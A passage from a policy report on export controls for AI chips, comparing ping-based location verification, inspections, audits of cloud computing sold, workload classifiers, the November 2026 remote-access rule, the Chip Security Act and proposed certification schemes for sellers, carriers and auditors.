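4. The server converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server gets a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal traveled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delay. Using several servers can narrow the area further, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

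This is precise enough for some countries but not others. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out both the Chinese island of Hainan, about 1,900 km away, and the Chinese mainland. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China. The time a chip spends signing also makes it appear farther away unless the server subtracts that time.

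A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, but a slow one could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from a compliant data center with a poor connection. Servers can reduce this ambiguity by sending many pings and keeping the fastest time, since congestion only adds delay. If a chip is always slow to reply, or never replies, officials have a reason to investigate but not proof of diversion.

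### Prototypes and Nvidia's software

The proposal comes largely from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank whose researchers judged delay-based schemes the most promising option in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Engineers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary and report no accuracy figure. The distances above are therefore theoretical limits, and performance across a busy commercial network could be worse.

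In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, its own software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling. The location feature works by timing communication with servers that Nvidia runs, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

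Fleet Intelligence was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Faisal reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that the software can track processors for US government audits.

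Nvidia has in effect attached a location test to a private form of trusted status. The rule would have covered Megaspeed, but it doesn't cover resellers or ordinary companies that buy servers. Nvidia would also again be checking its own customers.

The method looks cheap next to the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) would cost under $1 million and that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the network covered a million chips, that would be $2.50 to $12.50 per chip each year, at most 0.05 percent of a $25,000 price. These figures leave out the cost of investigators to follow up on chips that fail the test. They also come from IAPS, which has promoted the idea since 2024.

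### What a ping misses

Pings do not work between delivery and installation, but officials could partly close this gap by setting a deadline for connecting servers. If Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, had been required to connect its servers within 30 days of delivery, the servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have missed the deadline by mid-June, two months before Super Micro's audit. The replicas allegedly staged for inspectors would not have helped Company-1 meet the deadline, because a replica has no key and cannot reply to a ping.

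US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Trackers can show that a shipment left its planned route in transit, but they cover only shipments officials already suspect and work only until someone finds them.

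Smugglers can also attack the ping. Avellar and Grunewald describe three ways to do this, which are slowing replies to hide where a chip is, using unusually fast connections to make it seem closer, and taking control of a landmark server. Slowing a reply makes the chip look farther away, so it doesn't help the chip pass the check. Faster connections are a more serious problem. Signals travel about 1.5 times as fast in air or hollow fiber as in ordinary fiber, so a cautious regulator would assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond ping could be up to 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near high-risk countries and keeping a central register of each chip's approved location.

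The key may be the weakest part. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could potentially extract its key. A computer in the approved country might then respond in place of a chip that had left. They propose recognizing each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. Extracting keys takes skill and has to be repeated for every chip, so it is probably more practical for a government than for a small reseller.

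### The Georgetown comparison

The most detailed comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It covers five families of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, clues from the network a chip is connected to, and pings.

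They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means that officials can check the result, the result is close enough to the truth, an opponent would find it hard to fake, and officials can run the test again. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

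The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of the two remaining methods and the number of diverted chips each would detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

A server network costs about the same whether it checks ten thousand chips or a million, while each visit adds to the cost of inspections. The CSET researchers therefore expect the cost advantage of pings to increase as companies install more chips.

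Whether inspections find more diverted chips than pings depends on the cost of a visit, the number of sites and how often smugglers defeat the pings. A simple calculation illustrates this, using invented figures except for the network's cost. Suppose a visit costs $20,000, so the $12.5 million a year for the most expensive network would instead buy 625 visits. If chips are spread evenly over 5,000 sites and inspectors notice missing chips 95 percent of the time, they would find about 12 percent of the diverted chips. Pings would find more unless smugglers defeated them almost nine times in ten. With only 700 sites, inspectors would find about 85 percent, which is more than pings would find if smugglers defeated them one time in five. CSET found no scenario in which inspections did better, so its ranges presumably did not combine cheap visits, few sites and frequent evasion.

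That combination is more realistic for a small certified group, such as the ten or so applicants BIS expected for Data Center VEU. Two visits a year to ten sites, at $20,000 per visit, would cost $400,000, about a sixth of the cost of the cheapest server network. A government could use inspectors if it wanted to check only its certified buyers, but a network makes more sense if it also covers buyers that never applied.

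Location verification is the CSET researchers' preferred option. They conclude that it would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that no one can know how much smuggling the added costs would deter.

Following leads also costs money. If 1 percent of a million tracked chips were diverted, a test that flagged every diverted chip and 1 percent of the others would give officials 10,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. Those 19,900 alarms would be more than ten times the number of end-use checks BIS does in a year, so the bureau would have to group them by site and start where whole rooms of chips had stopped responding.

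### Documents, cameras and couriers

Avellar and Grunewald assess some of the same methods as CSET but disagree with it about one. The table compares their effectiveness ratings with CSET's judgments. The last column is based on how each method works.

| Method | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's judgment | Covers chips before installation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | Low | Not among its five families | Yes |
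| Physical inspection | High | Meets all four criteria | Yes, in a warehouse |
| Video inspection | Medium | Falls short on security | Yes, if cameras cover the warehouse |
| Random return requests (mail-in) | High | Falls short on security | Yes |
| Inventory software | Not rated | Falls short on security | Only through the operator's own records |
| Pings | High | Meets all four criteria | No |

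In a documentary trace, an auditor picks exported chips at random and follows them through the license, invoice, air waybill and warehouse receipts. Customs certification would help most with this method, because certified firms already have to keep many of these records. But Avellar and Grunewald limit the method to direct sales, because exporters have limited liability and officials have limited access to foreign resellers' books. Smugglers can also forge papers, so Avellar and Grunewald expect tracing to work only against people of low or moderate sophistication.

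Fixed video cameras can watch a room continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras watch nuclear material. A staff member can also carry a camera through the data center while an auditor gives directions that the staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. The main threat is an AI-generated feed that shows a compliant room. Avellar and Grunewald suggest countering it with encrypted streams, cameras that prove their identity and cameras that film one another. These measures make a feed harder to fake, but a remote auditor still cannot touch a server to check that it is real.

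Another proposed test is the random return request. An official would pick serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by an established courier to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check that the chips were genuine and return them. A chip diverted to Shenzhen would be unlikely to reach Kuala Lumpur in time, and because the request is for specific chips, the operator could not send others instead. Unlike a ping, the request also works for chips still in boxes.

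Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would add little to normal repairs. They cite a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. Whether they are right depends on the size of the site. By the sampling formula used earlier, 59 random requests give a 95 percent chance of catching an operator that has lost 5 percent of its chips. Those 59 returns are few next to the roughly 450 routine replacements a year at a site with 100,000 chips, but more than six times the usual nine at a site with 2,000. Smaller sites could instead face a few requests a year, which would still catch a firm that had lost most of its chips.

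Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET about security. They acknowledge that an owner could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica, and that embassy staff would need secure storage and training to notice. Most of these tricks would fail if the staff powered up each chip and tested its key, as they suggest for inspections. Their high rating is reasonable if staff run this test, but hard to defend otherwise.

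No method works well without a record of where each chip should be. CSET recommends that one body (BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party) be responsible for knowing every chip's intended location, even after several resales. It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Customs certification could supply data for the record of chip locations if certified distributors had to report each resale by serial number, which current AEO rules do not require.

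According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the AI Diffusion Rule required applicants for National Validated End User (VEU) status, a form of trusted status, to be able to verify that chips had not left the intended country, and BIS named delay-based verification as one way to do so. BIS never enforced the rule, so no operator had to show that it could verify this.

### The Chip Security Act

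Congress may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed to include all three. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

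The House committee's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text and notes that pings are one of about four options. Another is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman criticizes this wording because a diverter can prepare for a visit it expects. Rehman claims no legal training, but the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case supports this criticism.

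The choice of verification method will matter more than whether the act passes. According to Newsroom America, a company could also satisfy the draft with attestations, its own statements about where its chips are. If the Commerce Department accepted these, the act would add little to the self-assessments that AEO programs already collect. CSET recommends letting companies use any method that meets its four criteria during a testing period, after which BIS could choose the best.

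### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the act in March 2026, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence at foreign neoclouds is better evidence that the technology is feasible, at least for cooperative customers. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, since a demonstration on H100 chips doesn't show that a network would work when smugglers are trying to defeat it.

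Security specialists worry that any channel for tracking chips will give hackers a way in. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes this argument and objects that attaching the act to the defense bill has cut off debate. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, answers that a location check differs from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. This distinction is valid but limited. Signing a random number does not reveal a customer's data or let anyone turn the chip off. But new firmware that answers outside messages can contain mistakes, so Avellar and Grunewald want the component that answers pings to have only limited contact with the rest of the chip.

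Foreign buyers may distrust American chips despite engineers' assurances. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, as Schneier reported in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025). A buyer worried about tracking might turn to other suppliers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering for *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that he expects verification to help trade by letting the United States ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. That benefit depends on BIS speeding up approvals for buyers that accept the test, which the provisions described above do not guarantee.

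Privacy is another concern. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This reassures customers but weakens the check, since the company holding the data may also have sold the chips. CSET recommends having an independent party run the servers, which would serve both aims better because it could keep customers' data from the government without relying on sellers to report on their own buyers.

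The hardest objection to answer is that a location check cannot establish the end user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would return the same result in both cases. The test would still be useful for finding a chip in Shenzhen, where its presence is a violation regardless of who rents it.

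## What can be learned about how chips are used

It is harder to find out what a server computes than where it is or who owns it. A server that answers a query from Singapore within a few milliseconds is probably in or near Singapore, and a company register will usually give a name for its owner. But the machine looks the same whatever it computes. AI chips multiply and add large tables of numbers very fast, which helps an online shop predict which shoes a visitor will click on, a weapons laboratory simulate a shock wave moving through metal, and a company train a large language model. The operator loads the software for each use over the network after the server is installed, and can replace it in minutes.

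A customs officer who opened the crate would see identical hardware in all three cases. The license gives only the planned use. The size of the order is the one physical hint, since a shoe shop would have no obvious reason to buy 10,000 chips. But a small order does not rule out a dangerous use. Avellar and Grunewald point out that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptional amount of computing.

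### Prohibited uses and unsafe uses

US export rules restrict a fairly short list of uses. Americans who help train an AI model may need a license if they know that it will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for a company from a country under a US arms embargo. A license can add further conditions. Since November 2026, exporters and data centers have also needed a license to supply large amounts of computing to companies from those countries. With one exception, this applies regardless of what the companies compute.

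No export rule defines an unsafe use. A laboratory in Tokyo could train a powerful model without testing it for dangerous abilities, or store it so carelessly that thieves copied it, and still comply with every term of a chip license. Other laws may apply to the laboratory, such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, whether or not it owns the chips.

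Unlicensed use and unsafe use overlap less than one might expect. A supplier needs a license to rent thousands of chips to a Chinese hospital group that studies tumors, but not to rent as many to a reckless American developer. An auditor can check for unlicensed use by comparing the facts with the licensing rules. Until a legislature or regulator defines "safe", a certificate of safe use would only record the auditor's opinion.

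### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years BIS did not treat renting a chip as exporting it. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its rules, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent in Malaysia the chips that it could not import. BIS closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

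The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip with "knowledge" that a data center will use it to give covered customers a significant volume of computing, directly or indirectly. It does not regulate the rental itself. Covered customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), including China (and, for this purpose, Hong Kong). The Irish subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore a covered customer even if it rents chips in Norway. Because the rule works through exports, it appears not to reach a covered customer that rents chips inside the United States.

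The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100 chips. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, they would draw 1.1 megawatts, about a ninth of the size at which BIS had told exporters to look more closely.

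A customer can stay slightly below that threshold and still carry out a large training run. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same TPP as the H100. A tenant renting 750 of them around the clock could match that in about five months without its supplier needing a license. Because the threshold measures capacity at a given moment, the tenant could keep the chips for years and never cross it.

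An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's chips between two of its buildings if the buildings are "linked", meaning networked to share resources and work as a unit. Morrison Foerster suggests that firms with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered customers from the rest. Separation would also make an auditor's work easier. A tenant could still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. The tenant would find it awkward to train one large model across all ten but easy to run a finished model for users.

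The rule also covers changes after delivery, which customs certification mostly does not. If a data center begins to supply covered customers above the threshold a year after it bought its chips, the owner, operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license then, even if they had no part in the original export. Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence", which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries holds a stake in a customer or controls it, even through other companies. The test for the license itself is narrower and depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A cloud provider's files should show that a Singaporean tenant has a minority Chinese investor, but the investor alone would not trigger a license requirement.

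The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use, because it does not think they pose the same threat. It will judge other license applications case by case. The bureau says the control exists because it fears what large-scale computing makes possible, including better weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". But an operator does not have to show that its tenants do none of these things.

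The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A data center that was already supplying covered customers above the threshold must obtain a license, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 (90 days after the rule took effect) or "face future export restrictions". An operator that applied at once would meet that deadline if the decision took BIS's 2025 average of 62 days. If it took 180 days, the average wait for most of the exporters who answered the CSIS survey, the decision would come in May. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so BIS must interpret a rule it did not draft.

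The rule's most useful feature for verification is that it mostly depends on who the customer is and how much computing it gets, both of which can be found in a provider's ordinary business records. Only the recommender exemption depends on what the customer is computing, which is still just as hard to verify.

### What customers and sellers put on paper

Evidence of how chips are used ranges from a signed form to a meter inside the chip. The sources are listed below in rough order of how intrusive they are for the customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate the maturity of the paper-based checks, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates the technical ones.

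| Evidence | What it can establish | Who sees the data | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use statement | What the customer claims | The seller, and BIS if it asks | In use |
| Cross-check against the customer's business | Whether the claim is plausible | An auditor, mostly from public records | Needs some adaptation |
| Audit of KYC files | Whether the seller made its inquiries | An auditor, then BIS | Needs some adaptation |
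| Audit of computing sold | How much each customer received | The provider, then BIS or an auditor | New to export control |
| Workload records | What kind of computing it probably was | The provider, and anyone it shares them with | Works with cooperative users |
| Meters on the chip | How much the chip computed | Whoever can read the meter | Needs research |

An end-use statement proves only that someone signed it. GAO's undercover buyers signed a false one and got their goods. Statements are still legally useful, because a customer that has named its workloads and acknowledged the prohibited uses cannot easily plead ignorance later, and a provider whose logs conflict with a customer's statement would struggle to deny "knowledge". Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers declare their line of business, their intended workloads and the regions where they will use the chips. The best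 argument for such a form is that it costs almost nothing.

An auditor can then compare the statement with business registers, annual reports and financial statements. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory that uses an unusual amount of computing. The auditor can also check whether the customer could afford the chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 760 chips cost about $13 million a year, and an auditor could reasonably ask how a company with $3 million in revenue pays for them. These checks only catch implausible explanations, because a well-funded buyer can set up or acquire a company whose business would explain the computing, like the crash-simulation firm described earlier. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the method fits best where the risk of diversion is not high. They also want auditors with local knowledge to do it, because foreign records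 can be hard to obtain and a customer can falsify the copies it hands over.

Audits of know-your-customer files check how the seller vetted its customers. For each file, the seller collects the customer's ownership structure, directors, sites and intended use, screens the names against US government lists, and certifies that it resolved any red flags. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would also run software that compared the files with export licenses and shipping records to find large sales with no file. This could help catch sellers that avoid scrutiny by not reporting that a customer has crossed the reporting threshold.

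They rate these audits as medium in effectiveness, which seems right for checking buyers' identity but too high for checking how the chips are used. A complete file shows that the seller asked what the chips were for and recorded the answer, but not whether the answer was true. The file also dates from the sale, while the workload can change daily. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors who depend on the seller for work will tend to report that the files are in order, so BIS would need to assign the auditors and recheck some of their findings.

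### How much computing, and for whom

Auditing a cloud provider's sales gets closer to the question that the November rule asks. The provider already keeps the data for billing: which chips it allocated to each customer, for how long, and how heavily the customer used them. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report the total for each large customer twice a year, calculated as

computing = peak speed of a chip × utilization × seconds in use × number of chips.

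A customer that used 760 H100 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed would have done about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the level at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. The November rule requires a simpler figure, the capacity available to all covered customers at any one time. An auditor can take this from the allocation logs without estimating utilization.

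The provider compiles these logs, so a dishonest provider can leave a customer out. An auditor can limit the damage by starting from the number of chips in the building. For example, a site with 2,000 chips could supply 4.32 million chip-hours over 90 days. If the logs show 3 million sold and the provider describes the rest as idle, a hidden tenant could be using up to 1.32 million, equal to about 610 chips running around the clock. The auditor can check the provider's explanation against the electricity meter, because idle chips draw far less power than busy ones. The least reliable part of this method is the chip count, because of the problems with replicas and serial numbers described earlier.

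Resale is harder to follow. A tenant may rent 5,000 chips and sell time on them to its own customers, and the provider's logs would show only one tenant. The November rule covers indirect access, so the provider has to ask the tenant about resale, but an auditor can't check the answer without also seeing the tenant's logs. A covered customer can also spread its rentals over many providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share warning signs with one another, as American banks are allowed to do when they suspect money laundering. No such arrangement exists for cloud computing.

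These audits would establish volume and, if the customer files are accurate, the recipient, but not the type of work. Avellar and Grunewald count them as a check on end use because a cap on computing also limits what the chips can be used for. That reasoning is fair for training large models, but much less so for weapons work that needs only a few racks.

### Reading the workload from outside

Someone monitoring power, network traffic and chip activity can often tell whether chips are training a large model or answering users' questions, without reading any code or data. In training, thousands of chips repeat the same step together for weeks, draw high and steady power, and exchange results over the network after each step. A service that answers users' questions is busier during the day than at night.

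Ansari reports that classifiers (programs trained to sort examples into categories) have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The researchers trained them on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public set of workload records from a university computing center. The classifiers used power consumption and network traffic for the whole cluster, and processor and memory activity for each machine. Another signal is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result, because AI workloads consist largely of that operation.

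A classifier's accuracy means little without knowing how common AI training is among the jobs it checks. If 5 percent of 1,000 jobs were AI training and the classifier were right about 95 percent of both training and other jobs, it would correctly flag about 48 training jobs and wrongly flag about 48 others, so half its alarms would be false. That could be tolerable for a provider checking its ten largest tenants by telephone, but it is a poor basis for a penalty.

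The university's users also had no reason to disguise their work. A tenant that wanted to hide a training run could add pointless work to change the pattern, pause at intervals, or divide the run among several providers. Each tactic wastes computing or time, and nobody has systematically tested how well the classifiers work against them. Ansari reports that accuracy falls when training is spread across providers, and judges that the method could be deployed now in cooperative settings but needs some engineering work before it can be used against evasion.

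Power records alone give cruder evidence of how chips are used. Training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. In a 10-megawatt data center that is 1.5 percent of the load, too little for an outside observer to notice. The 1.1 megawatts of a tenant at the November threshold would be easier to see, but climate models, molecular simulations and financial calculations can keep chips just as busy. Ansari found no published study that measures how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Until one exists, power data is better suited to catching a provider that falsely claims its chips are idle than to identifying what busy chips are doing.

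Even a perfect detector of AI training would not resolve two of the rule's concerns. It would not find a weapons simulation, which resembles any other engineering simulation. It also would not settle a claim to the recommender exemption, because companies train recommender systems too, and some of those systems use the same kind of neural network as a language model. ByteDance, for example, runs the video app Douyin on recommendations and also develops the Doubao family of language models. If a company like that rented a large cluster for recommendations and trained a language model on it at weekends, a classifier could well report AI training all week, which would be correct but would not reveal the switch.

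Chips could in principle meter their own use, though a meter would measure only how much computing a chip had done. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and software that the owner controls can access them. Ansari describes two more secure designs. One would scatter small security blocks over the chip, each with an allowance of computing that runs down with use. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The other would put a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it could monitor everything going in and out of the chip, but how much this would slow the chip is unknown. Neither exists as a working product. By one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If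 work began now, that process would finish between 2032 and 2034.

### Keeping customers' secrets

Cloud providers have reasons to resist most of this. Their customers pay for computing that outsiders can't inspect. A pharmaceutical company, for example, would not want a foreign government, or an auditor who also visits its competitors, to learn that it had tripled its computing the month before a patent filing. Customer lists are trade secrets, and some countries' laws may forbid providers to share them, so BIS lets applicants for Data Center VEU status omit them where the law requires. Providers may also fear losing buyers to a competitor that reports less, possibly one running Chinese chips.

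The most practical way to learn about chip use is to measure how much computing each customer uses. Egan and Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, would have providers track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approached a regulatory threshold, without inspecting the customer's data or code. Providers already have these numbers. If this approach were applied to the November rule, which limits capacity, a warning at half the threshold would come at about 380 H100 chips. Providers could leave customers far below that level out of their reports, so most small businesses and universities would notice no change.

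Governments can also limit who receives the figures. If an accredited auditor examined the logs and told BIS only which tenants had crossed the threshold without a license, the bureau would not see the rest of the customer list. This depends on the auditor's honesty and on rules that bar it from working for the provider's competitors. Sharing warning signs among providers is harder to reconcile with secrecy, since each would learn something about the others' customers. They could share only the names of tenants that had passed a warning level, but for a large customer, that may be the information that needs to stay secret.

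Protecting customers' privacy limits what an auditor can verify, and better engineering will not wholly remove that limit, because an auditor who sees only totals can vouch only for totals. Totals are enough for most customers, since the rule requires nothing else about them. They are not enough for the recommender exemption, but BIS could put the burden of proof on the company that wants it. A retailer that claimed to use its 5,000 rented chips only to rank products could let an auditor see what kinds of models it trains, how large they are, and whether the finished systems answer requests from its shopping site. A company that preferred to keep those details private could apply for a license like other companies.

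## Proposed certification schemes for faster chip trade

Buyers have little reason to accept location tests, inspections or audits of their tenants unless they get something in return. Several proposals would shorten their wait for a license or remove the need for one, and two US rules from 2026 already offer similar benefits to some buyers. The schemes differ mainly in who is trusted.

### Certified sellers and carriers

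The proposal closest to a customs trusted-trader program comes from Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (April 2024). Harithas argued that officials have little chance of tracing smuggled chips once they leave the first port, so governments should decide in advance who may sell and carry chips instead of blacklisting firms after they misbehave.

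Distributors, resellers and logistics firms would have to attend a workshop on export rules, smugglers' tactics and customer screening. A BIS or local customs official would then test them, perhaps with multiple-choice questions and form-filling exercises. They would take a refresher at least once a year. A seller could lose its certificate if a BIS audit or spot check found that it had been careless about its customers.

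Each sale would come with a digital waybill, a tamper-resistant shipping document with a scannable code and details of the goods, their value and destination. The buyer would have to name a preapproved carrier at the point of sale, or the seller would cancel the order. Harithas's criteria for carriers closely resemble AEO standards and include a five-year record, sound finances, background checks on staff and orderly documents. Carriers would report to BIS each month any consignment that had not arrived within two to four weeks.

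Carriers that submitted to BIS audits after the first year would be rewarded with green-lane customs treatment at the ports they use. Sellers would earn a share of the fee on each waybill, which buyers would presumably pay.

The waybill would help most with chips that disappear in transit. By Harithas's count, one small freight box holds 609 H100 chips, worth about $24 million at the report's price of $40,000 each. With the waybill, BIS would normally learn of a missing box within two months, while the first Data Center VEU report on the loss could take more than six.

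But in the largest alleged diversion case, the delivery succeeded, so Company-1 would have signed for its servers and the carrier would have had nothing to report. A smuggler who later ships a server under a false description, as in the two Malaysian seizures, would not use the waybill, so it can't identify that server either.

Harithas designed the workshop for small resellers that break the rules out of ignorance, and for them it could well be worth the modest cost. It would not stop dishonest resellers, who could also pass its multiple-choice test. The green lane for carriers looks like a mistake because lighter inspection would make it easier for smugglers to use them. Air and sea carriers were involved in most of the incidents that GAO counted among CTPAT members, although smugglers may have used them without their knowledge.

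### Auditors who visit after delivery

*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Onni Aarne and Grunewald, proposes checks that begin after the point where Harithas's scheme ends. Importers of AI chips would have to hire a private audit firm accredited by BIS, which would follow a BIS-approved audit plan. Auditors would normally make random visits to the data center, count the servers, and pick a few for closer inspection. They could also develop cheaper methods.

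BIS could make an audit a condition of a license. It could also waive the license for exports that have an approved auditor, which would speed up trade. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS, chip manufacturers and new specialist firms could apply for accreditation. BIS could penalize an auditor that failed to carry out its plan. Avellar and Grunewald point out that no such accreditation system exists yet.

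Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. They consider this an upper bound because they expect auditors to compete to find cheaper methods.

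These figures imply 840 visits a year at about $3,000 each, which seems low for a trip to a foreign data center. At $20,000 per visit, the figure used earlier to compare visits with pings, the program would cost $16.8 million a year. That is about $17 per chip, or 0.03 percent of the $50,000 price that their estimate implies, so expense is a poor reason to reject the idea even if visits cost seven times what they assume.

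The number of sites matters more. At seventy inspections a month, auditors could visit 420 sites once each in six months, with an average of about 2,400 chips per site. But operators could then relax after each visit. If the visits came at random times, each site would need an average of three in six months for a 95 percent chance of at least one, so 420 visits would cover only 140 sites of equal size, with about 7,100 chips each. The estimate is plausible if a few large data centers hold most of the chips, but much too low if resellers have spread them across many sites.

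It also assumes that auditors notice a diversion once they are on site. An auditor who only counted servers would miss replicas. An auditor who powered up five servers chosen at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one replica if half the servers were replicas, but about a 10 percent chance if 2 percent were.

If the 95 percent detection rate held in practice, the penalty and the value of the lost status would together have to exceed about $53 million to deter the $50 million diversion in the earlier example, compared with $500 million at a 10 percent detection rate. Large operators could plausibly lose that much, but a shell company with no assets still could not.

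The scheme's weak point is that importers would hire their own auditors. Aarne and Grunewald want auditors to compete for importers' business, which makes the scheme "market-powered". Competition would reward auditors for finding cheaper methods, but importers could also choose lenient auditors, as plants in Gujarat apparently did. A dishonest importer could pay well for leniency. In Harithas's example, a smuggler who sells an H100 for three times its price makes $80,000 on one chip, about 27 times the implied cost of a visit.

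BIS could keep most of the benefit by copying the Gujarat reforms. Rechecking a fifth of the visits would take 168 trips a year per million chips, slightly more than the average BIS officer abroad handled in 2025. BIS should also bar manufacturers from auditing their own customers. Nvidia in effect audited its customer Megaspeed.

With high uncertainty, Aarne and Grunewald estimate that three BIS employees could set up the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it. Fourteen employees would equal about 6 percent of the enforcement positions BIS had in fiscal year 2024. The estimate presumably does not include investigators to follow up on what auditors find.

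### Firms trusted because they are American

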